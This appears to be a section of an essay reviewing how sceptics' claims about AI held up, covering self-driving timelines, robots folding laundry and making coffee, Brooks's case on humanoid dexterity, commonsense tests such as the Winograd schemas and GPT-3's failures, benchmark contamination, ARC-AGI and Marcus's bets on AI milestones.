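Brooks first saw evidence of a car driving itself on a freeway in 1987, at a talk about Ernst Dickmanns's work near Munich. Waymo opened its public service 33 years later, and reached 14 cities after 39. The gaps are 15 and 21 years if counted from the 2005 desert race, and 11 and 17 if counted from Google's project in 2009. Even the shortest gap is more than twice as long as the longest timeline promised in the executives' table.

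Part of the reason is statistical. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers then averaged 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a fleet covering *n* miles with no deaths is about *e*<sup>−1.09*n*/100,000,000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Stanford's winning car had driven 132 miles, about one two-millionth of the 275 million.

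Other kinds of AI advanced while self-driving lagged behind. Programs began beating the best Go players in 2016, four years before Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs, and language models were passing the bar exam while driverless taxis still served only a handful of American cities.

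## What became of the claims that machines could not fold, cook or clean?

A self-driving car has to avoid contact, but a robot that folds laundry or loads a dishwasher has to touch things all the time, so small errors matter more. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robots for Epoch AI, that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

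Claims that machines could not do housework have held up better than the claims about seeing and driving. As of late 2026, nearly twenty years after Wozniak's remark about coffee, robots still cannot run a household without help. But they have folded more than 200,000 towels for paying customers, and some of the sceptics' reasons have proved wrong even where their conclusions remain correct.

### Why is handling so hard?

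Six numbers describe a mug's position and orientation, but no short list of numbers describes a crumpled towel, whose shape changes whenever the robot pulls on it. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust.AI, compares a wooden block, which can lie on any of six sides, with a towel, which can bunch up in countless ways.

A camera image can also show an object's shape without making clear its weight, its friction or even whether the gripper is touching it (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). People judge these things by feel, often without noticing.

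Errors also add up over a long task. If a robot gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 98% per step, it would finish a 20-step chore only 67% of the time. To finish 98% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. People avoid this problem by recognising that something has gone wrong and working out how to correct it. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at QUT in Australia, considers this the hardest part for a robot.

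A robot that learns by copying people can also make a small slip that leaves a shirt in a position no demonstration covered, where the robot is more likely to slip again. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University showed that, in the worst case, the total error from such slips grows with the square of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long could produce a hundred times as much error.

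Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) observes that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone knows how and nobody can put it into words. Recording the movements is slow, since someone often has to reset the scene after each attempt. Value The Markets' *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* repeats an estimate by Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, that humanoid robots are about 100,000 years behind other AI in training data. That is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. The estimate conveys the size of the gap but doesn't indicate how much data a robot would need.

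### From one towel to 200,000

In 2010 Jeremy Maitin-Shepard, Pieter Abbeel and colleagues at Berkeley had a two-armed robot fold towels that were new to it. The robot picked a towel off a table and turned it in front of its cameras to locate the corners. It changed its grip until it held two neighbouring corners, then pulled the towel straight, folded it and put it on a stack. It succeeded in all 50 single-towel trials but took about 25 minutes per towel.

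In a narrow sense, a machine could reliably fold towels 16 years ago. But the method relied on a towel's corners, so it would not have worked on a sweater, and at two or three towels an hour, the machine was too slow to be useful to a laundry.

Most recent progress comes from robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. Many of them are vision-language-action models, which take in pictures and an instruction and produce movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced a model called RT-2. Such a model works roughly as follows:

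1. Cameras on the robot, often including one on each wrist, take pictures. The software cuts each picture into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
2. The software does the same with the instruction, such as "fold the shirt", producing one list for each word or part of a word. Many models also receive the current angles of the robot's joints.
3. A neural network combines all these lists. It has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can connect the word "sleeve" with the part of the picture that shows one.
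4. The network produces the next movements. RT-2 does this much as a language model produces words: it divides the range of each movement into 256 levels and picks one.
5. A controller turns the movements into commands for the motors. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, used another method for the fourth step in its first model, π0, released in 2024. During training, the software mixes a recorded sequence of movements *A* with random numbers *ε* to get *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recording itself). The network learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recording. To control a real robot, it starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps in the predicted direction. This produces a smooth sequence of up to 50 small movements, enough for about a second.

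The recordings come largely from people who steer the robot by remote control. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says someone typically takes the robot through a task hundreds of times before engineers train a model to copy it. The earlier training on pictures and text helps because it already covers what a teapot is and why someone might fill it.

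These models fold far more kinds of laundry than the Berkeley robot could. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success with T-shirts and shorts and 75% with harder items such as jeans. In an unfamiliar home, the company's robot folded 50 items it had not seen in training, but it took about five times as long as a person on simple items and about twenty times as long on an inside-out T-shirt.

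Another company, DYNA Robotics, has the best evidence of commercial use. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with 99.4% success. That is about one napkin every 100 seconds, which DYNA puts at about 60% of human speed, though that estimate is generous unless the folds were elaborate. DYNA's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. Robots are thus already folding identical towels commercially, though a sceptic who said in 2010 that no robot would soon fold a family's washing was right for well over a decade.

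### The coffee test

Wozniak's 2007 remark became the basis of a well-known test in which a robot must enter an ordinary home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup. Gary Marcus later extended the idea to cooking in any kitchen.

Wozniak's claim that a robot would never make coffee, taken literally, held for about ten years. By 2017 a café in San Francisco had a robot arm serving coffee from automatic machines, though engineers had built the whole booth around it. In January 2024 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot putting a pod into a home coffee machine and starting it, after about ten hours of training on videos of people. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a robot had made espresso for 13 hours on a professional machine, but neither it nor the earlier robots had to find their way around a stranger's kitchen.

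Probably no robot has yet passed the harder test of making coffee in an unfamiliar home. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain listed unfamiliar appliance controls as an unsolved problem, even for the chores robots did best. Wozniak was therefore wrong about coffee in general, but he has been right for 19 years about coffee in an unfamiliar home. His remark that intelligent machines would come "very slowly" was too vague to score.

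### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson demonstrated 15 everyday tasks as challenges for robots, divided into five events with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each. The tasks included getting through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. He wanted to draw attention away from robots that dance and box, since people would rather have robots that do chores.

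He also meant the tasks as a forecast. He told Scientific American that he expected someone to do a few bronze tasks in the first month or two and more of the silver and gold ones over the next six months, and that the hardest might take a year to a year and a half. He chose tasks that he thought existing methods could not manage. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him explaining that he thought spreading peanut butter would need a sense of force, and that handling keys or turning socks would need a hand with many fingers.

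Physical Intelligence did 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months, using cameras and simple two-fingered grippers. "I was wrong on all those counts," Holson wrote. The company won gold in three events and silver in the other two. It missed the remaining golds because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt and could peel an orange only with a metal tool, which the rules did not allow.

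The company adapted an existing model to each task, usually with less than nine hours of recorded examples. On average, the robots completed a task 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through. The company also trained a standard vision-language model that had no earlier practice on robots on the same tasks. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average. This suggests that the robots succeeded because of handling experience from other chores, not just knowledge from the web.

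Holson's claim about tasks was too pessimistic about what robots could do in demonstrations. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the sequel in which he set harder tasks, he put the error at about a year and three months. But a robot that succeeds only half the time is not much use in a home. Holson warned that the robots might fail if the table, lighting or sock changed, and that each step towards handling such changes seemed to need about ten times as much data. Even so, he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six.

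He did not argue that other kinds of AI would have to wait, so he gets no second score. If anything, he warned in his original challenge against the opposite mistake of assuming that a robot able to fold laundry could necessarily do anything else. Basic folding happens to suit current methods, because a pinch grip is enough, a camera can show whether the grip has worked, and an error of a centimetre or more does little harm.

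### What worked in early 2026

Demonstrations can mislead because companies choose which ones to publish. Rivière and Denain tried to allow for this by judging robots' performance on concrete tasks by reliability, speed, cost and transfer. For each task, they rated the robot that did it best.

| Task | Rating, February 2026 | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place varied warehouse goods | In production | Amazon's Vulcan arm works at close to human speed; roboticists put reliability in such warehouses above 99% |
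| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab | Figure's humanoid got over 95% right in an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Works in the lab | DYNA folds towels commercially, but nobody sells a service for the full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Works in the lab | Physical Intelligence's robot made beds and put clothes away in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
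| Clean a kitchen | Serious limits in the lab | Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher, but not with forks or knives |
| Water plants | Serious limits in the lab | One humanoid poured water on the leaves and the floor |
| Take out the rubbish | Serious limits in the lab | No robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin and closed it |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Robots had grilled meat and made sandwiches, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad |

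Most of these robots were two to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain did not think this was the main problem, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and someone who is out at work doesn't mind if the folding takes all afternoon.

Transfer to new objects and rooms was considered the main obstacle. A warehouse owner can arrange the building around a robot and keep it that way, but a family buys new pans and moves the furniture, and does not want to retrain the robot each time. Most robots were shown working with the same objects and in the same rooms used in training. Even small changes can make a task harder for a robot. When Google DeepMind taught a robot to lace shoes, it succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version after 2,000 training demonstrations, but only 40% on a messier version after 3,000.

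Cooking combines several of these problems. Kitchens differ, ingredients vary, and a cook can't undo a burnt onion. Nobody had shown a robot that could learn a new recipe from a few examples by building on dishes it could already make.

In April 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported that robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index. This is consistent with the higher 52% success rate on Holson's tasks, because Physical Intelligence had trained its robots specifically on those tasks, and success rates depend heavily on how much the test differs from the training.

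### The rest of 2026

Progress sped up later in the year. OODA Loop's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain can* describes a newer model, π0.7, that carried out tasks nobody had explicitly trained it on. Physical Intelligence's researchers had not expected this. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) showed its Gemini Robotics 2 model tying knots and sealing a plastic bag with a five-fingered hand, but admitted that its robots still needed to move faster.

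Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out in November, and Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) presented it as the company's most capable model of this kind. According to a Chinese news report (智东西, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026), its success rate was 93% at closing a toolbox lid and 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, compared with 0 on both tasks for an earlier model.

Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and put them into the right containers. One model kept track of the whole job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

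That is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but it still means a mistake in one attempt out of 25. Warehouse robots already do better on simpler jobs. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or how long the trial lasted. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, whereas with 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be only about 95% to 97%. The trial is also weak evidence of how the robot would perform in homes, since a factory can keep its bins and brackets the same every day.

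General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and had the model paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. The fifth attempt was strikingly good.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested such models more systematically, on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts per task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, and the runner-up, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded in 43.

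The average combines very different results on individual tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a given tune on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor. But even in a simulation, where mistakes do no damage, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine.

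新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a similar result from another simulated contest, in which four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space but lost to one of them at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. A model could recognise a pot but still hold it badly until someone told it to use the handles. Anthropic found that language models handled objects far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model than when they controlled the robot directly. The vision-language-action model did better still without a supervisor, except on tasks it could not do alone.

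These gaps may close quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks. The share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the three months to November 2026. Playground calculates that if this pace holds, within a year the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test on real robots. Three months is a short period to base a forecast on, and most of the tasks on real robots remained unsolved. But the February ratings are probably already too low for some chores.

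### Who is controlling the robot?

People remotely control some of the robots that seem to do housework. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a home humanoid that costs $20,000, or $500 a month. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it, an employee in a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did for her, and Neo took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let owners book a remote operator for chores that Neo had not learned. That was before the first deliveries, so Neo may do more by itself now.

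Other companies combine autonomy with remote human help. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's that ran by itself 92% of the time and needed human help for the rest, nearly five minutes in every hour. That may suit a business where one person watches several robots, but it is less attractive in a home, where a stranger would have to look through a camera to help.

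A remotely operated robot doing a chore can't refute a sceptic's claim that machines can't do it, because a person is controlling the robot. It does show that the robot's arms and grippers are good enough for the job, at least when a person guides them. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence therefore argue, in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, that the main limit on robots has been the intelligence of their software, not their hardware.

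### Brooks's case against humanoid dexterity

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argued that companies such as Tesla and Figure were wasting money by training humanoids on videos of people's hands. Dexterity here means skill at the full range of things people do with their hands. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

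He argues that software learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. Speech software, for example, cuts sound into pieces of about 25 milliseconds and splits each piece into bands of high and low frequencies. Engineers could do this because they had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand a telephone call. Nobody has done the same for touch, and we have no established way to record, store and play back a touch.

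Brooks then argues that people need touch to handle objects. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. Brooks concludes that no amount of video can give a robot all the information it needs. He also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most learn to react to their current sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expected it to take more than ten years before anyone made money from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

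Brooks's readers raised good objections. One pointed out that a person who has always relied on touch will struggle without it, but a machine that never had touch may learn the same task from other signals. Brooks answered that he didn't object to other sensors, only to the claim that ordinary cameras would be enough. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and lives independently. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that without touch nobody could find the right object in a bag they can't see into.

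A third reader compared robots with language models. Sceptics had thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and Brooks himself admits the models' success surprised him. But the reader also gave the best reason to doubt the comparison, that language models had the whole web to learn from.

The Robot Olympics tested part of this dispute. Brooks had used two of his colleague Holson's tasks, hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, as examples of what humanoids could not do. Within three months, Physical Intelligence's robot had cleaned off the peanut butter using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the bread giving way under the knife, which lets the model estimate the force. The robot could not hang up the shirt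 because its gripper was too wide. That failure supports Brooks's view, that hands matter, more than it supports Hausman and Springenberg's.

Brooks seems to have been wrong that robots need a sense of touch for many everyday tasks. His conclusion is still better supported than his reasons for it, because Physical Intelligence's robots were not humanoids with human-like hands, failed about half the time, and were still a long way from finding keys at the bottom of a bag. Brooks also warns that large robots are dangerous, since a robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much and can seriously hurt someone if it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which would be difficult in a kitchen.

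In January 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hoped for them by 2040. In January 2026 he added that the robot hands in practical use would still be far worse than human ones after 2036. Both predictions remain open. The first may be disputed, because companies already sell hands with five jointed fingers and he did not define how skilled a hand must be to count as dexterous. Minas Liarokapis, who organised a humanoid robot contest in Greece in 2025, told reporters that robots would need more than ten years to do skilled work in homes, a prediction nobody can confirm before 2035.

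Brooks and Liarokapis can be judged only on their claims about robots, because neither argued that other kinds of AI depended on progress in robot hands. LeCun did link physical skill to AI more broadly. His comparison with a ten-year-old still holds against robots that need hours of recorded examples, although Figure's robot has loaded a dishwasher. His forecast about human-level AI remains unsettled, but AI has advanced in intellectual work without first mastering housework. Physical Intelligence noted in December 2025 that language models that could solve Olympiad mathematics problems could not write down the answer with a pencil.

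## What became of the claims that machines lacked physical common sense?

Some researchers claimed that a system trained only on text could not answer even a child's questions about cups, tables and suitcases, because people learn about such things by living among them. This was much easier to test than a claim about housework, since anyone with access to a model could type in a question. Within a few years, models could answer most of the published questions correctly, though critics doubted that the right answers showed understanding.

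### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge. In its best-known item, a program is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must identify what is too large. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains why the test looked hard to cheat. The two versions of each sentence differ by a word or so, so a simple rule such as "choose the nearer noun" gets one right and the other wrong, and averages 50%. The designers also tried to exclude sentences that word associations could settle. People score about 95%, usually without noticing that the sentences are ambiguous. A program seemed to need knowledge such as the fact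 that a big object won't fit into a small container.

In 2016, six programs entered the only Winograd schema contest ever held. They faced 60 pronoun problems similar to Winograd schemas, taken from existing texts, and the best program got 58% right. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection of schemas to 2018, at 57.1%. Scores then rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

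The improvement came from language models, which can estimate how probable a piece of text is. A program can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and pick the more probable sentence. The system that scored 90.1% had also trained on about 44,000 similar problems written by paid online workers.

Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original items, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus were among those who concluded that the test had not measured common sense. Kocijan and colleagues cite Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed the high scores on lenient marking, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge picked up from the huge training texts. When Elazar's group corrected for these, scores fell significantly.

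Word associations explain little of the 90% score. Other researchers had found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set were easy to solve that way. In one, the solver must decide whether a tree or the roof it fell on needs to be "repaired". Even if the best system got all 37 right, it also got about 89% of the others right.

The more serious objection is that a model may resolve the pronoun without being able to use the same fact elsewhere. Someone who knows that a large object won't fit into a small box can use that fact to pack a car or follow a film, but success with the trophy sentence doesn't show that a model can do either. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) makes a similar point about language benchmarks in general, which often let programs learn statistical shortcuts to the right answers.

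Some researchers had predicted this outcome. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques but no understanding. Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he achieved the 72.5%.

The challenge's designers reversed the reassurance argument, believing that whoever solved this easy-looking task could build machines with abilities thought unique to people. They were wrong at the time, since the systems that solved it in 2019 could do little else.

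### Grape juice and a table saw

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text fluently. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued that it had little idea what the text meant. A colleague with access to GPT-3 ran their prompts, each the beginning of a short story for the model to continue.

In one prompt given to GPT-3, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 proposed removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw, which is built into a bench. In a third, a lawyer finds that his trousers are stained, and GPT-3 had him go to court in a bathing suit.

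Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learned correlations between words "and nothing more". They doubted it was an important step towards artificial general intelligence and thought a hundred times more training data had helped only a bit.

Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 of their tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, and counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They disclosed that they had designed the prompts to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well. They therefore called the totals "essentially meaningless". The failures were real, but they don't show how often GPT-3 would fail on ordinary questions.

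The phrasing of the prompt also mattered. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* describes a user who framed the prompt as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, then asked questions like those Marcus had used against the previous model. GPT-3 answered them well. Marcus and Davis reasonably replied to such results that nobody could know in advance which wording would work.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and, in *My Bet*, scored it 4.5 out of 6. It now suggested taking the legs off the table, and in its continuation of the juice prompt the person who drank the juice survived. Alexander argued that each flaw Marcus found tended to disappear in the next model within a year or two.

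In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) rightly objected that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but not decline. GPT-3's answers varied between attempts, so if it had got a random 45% right each time, retesting six failures would have produced nearly three successes without any improvement. When Davis and Marcus reran 80 examples, successes rose only from 45% to 50%. But they marked strictly. They failed one answer about eating soup without a spoon because it proposed a fork as a fallback after sensibly suggesting asking the waiter for a spoon. They agreed that the newer version gave far fewer bizarre answers.

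The next model, GPT-4, improved much more. In 2023 a user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, nine of which Marcus had first used on GPT-2. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that the model got every one right.

Marcus and Davis did not say how long the failures would last, so their article contains no forecast to score. Their explanation has held up badly, because models that still learned mainly by predicting text stopped making these mistakes in under three years. Their warning about reliability has held up better. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. By then Marcus and Alexander agreed that new models would fix old mistakes and make others, but they disagreed about whether the remaining mistakes showed that the models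 lacked something.

### The object on the table

LeCun doubted that text alone could teach a model about the physical world, and he gave an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. If someone pushes a table with an object on it, the object obviously moves too. LeCun believed that no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

LeCun's prediction that models would never manage this was proved wrong in little more than a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 had handled such physical reasoning with ease. Later models usually add that the object may slide or topple if the push is sudden, which is a better answer than LeCun's. GPT-4 could also accept pictures, so its success doesn't perfectly test whether a model can learn this from text alone, but text-only models such as DeepSeek's R1 can also answer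 the question.

LeCun was probably right that few people write down that objects move with the table they sit on. But text contains the fact indirectly, in stories about waiters who carry trays of glasses or removal men who forget to clear a desk. A model that learns to predict what happens next in many such stories can pick up the fact even if no story states it.

LeCun's table example no longer supports his wider inference about human-level AI. He has kept the general claim, but in a version too vague to score. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday things that need some common sense and planning.

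### Had the models seen the answers before?

As with Karpathy's photograph of Obama, models may have memorised the answers to published questions, a problem that researchers call contamination.

Marcus and Davis wrote in their article that the natural solutions to the table problem are to tip the table on its side or take off its legs. In 2022 GPT-3 gave Davis and Marcus the first answer and Alexander the second. It might have learned these answers from the article, but most people would also give them.

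Some people also suspected deliberate fixes. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a question about a meaningless statistical correlation. GPT-3 at first invented explanations for the correlation, but later gave the same sensible answer every time. By then, OpenAI had paid about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for training, though this was meant to make the model more helpful in general. There is no good evidence that anyone patched Marcus's examples one by one.

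The best check is to ask something new. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each of Marcus's and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. For GPT-4, researchers at Microsoft made up a puzzle about how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models* reproduces the start of GPT-4's answer, which put the book flat at the bottom and then spread the eggs out in a three-by-three square to support the laptop. GPT-4 could hardly have copied that from the web, but one good answer is weak evidence of reliability.

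Other fresh questions revealed weaknesses. In *On logic and generative AI*, Gurevich and Blass (2024) report asking Google's Gemini on April 29, 2024, how many animals there would be if someone put two of one kind and three of another into a closed space. Gemini answered that there would be five, and still five after a month. Its answers didn't account for the possibility that some might eat the others, die or breed. Gemini's answer was better in early May, but two attempts can't show whether Google had improved the model or the answers simply varied.

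Larger studies found the same mixture. In 2024 Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice counts too. Most models usually got it wrong, and their success rates changed sharply when the researchers altered only the numbers, as one would expect from models that had learned typical wordings better than the relationship itself.

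The maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained released SimpleBench the same year and keeps most of its questions secret. One published example asks how many whole ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after several minutes, and includes irrelevant arithmetic. People averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4%. Since most questions are secret, memorised answers can't explain most of the gain, so models were getting better at everyday reasoning, even if more slowly than the published examples suggested.

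### ARC-AGI: puzzles that people find easy

In 2019, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, to make memorised answers almost useless. Each puzzle has its own rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines on black, and in the second, every area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. The solver must get every square of the answer right.

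Most people can do this without training. Language models did very badly for years, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid format but made the rules harder to find. A task may combine several rules, or use a small shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3%.

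ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid pairs with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls and the goal, then plan through increasingly difficult levels. The score also depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game when the benchmark launched in March, while frontier models scored under 1%.

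Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives for Claude Fable 5.2. The gap of nearly 30 points between Astra's two scores shows that a low score can reflect how testers connect a model to a task as well as what the model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

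When the benchmark's makers launched a prize in June 2024, they concluded from low scores that progress towards artificial general intelligence had stalled and that the field needed new ideas. Six months later, o3's results made this look too gloomy, though Chollet regarded the model's long reasoning as the kind of new idea that had been needed. He also wrote that general intelligence would have arrived when nobody could create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that definition, a low score shows that AI is not yet fully general.

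They did not infer that AI would have to solve the puzzles before it could gain other advanced abilities. That inference would have been a mistake, because AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months before frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

### Marcus's milestones

Marcus went further than most sceptics by naming tasks and a date. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. Marcus replied with five things he said AI would still be unable to do in 2029, and offered to concede if AI could do three of them. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, raised the proposed stake to $500,000, but Musk did not take the bet.

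In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* sets out the terms, under which Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if he does. Brundage would therefore need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

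Four tasks appear on both lists. Nobody has judged either contest yet, so these ratings rest on public evidence.

| Task | Which list | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and characters' motives | Both | Probably yes, but without a decisive public test |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Both | Probably yes |
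| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Both | Unclear: models write much longer programs, but not reliably without bugs |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Very probably yes |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | 2022 | No |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | 2024 | Unclear |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | 2024 | Shown for ARC-AGI-3's simple games, but not for almost any game |
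| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | 2024 | Probably yes, if software checks the citations |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | 2024 | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | 2024 | Not shown |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | 2024 | Arguably yes, in mathematics |

The rating for novels depends partly on how much models have improved since 2024. That year Marzena Karpinska and colleagues gave models pairs of nearly identical claims about recent novels, one true and one false. GPT-4o judged both claims correctly in only about 56% of pairs. The coding task may be unfair, because few human programmers can reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug. In February 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a roughly 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). It passed 99% of a demanding set of tests, which is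 impressive, but it still had bugs.

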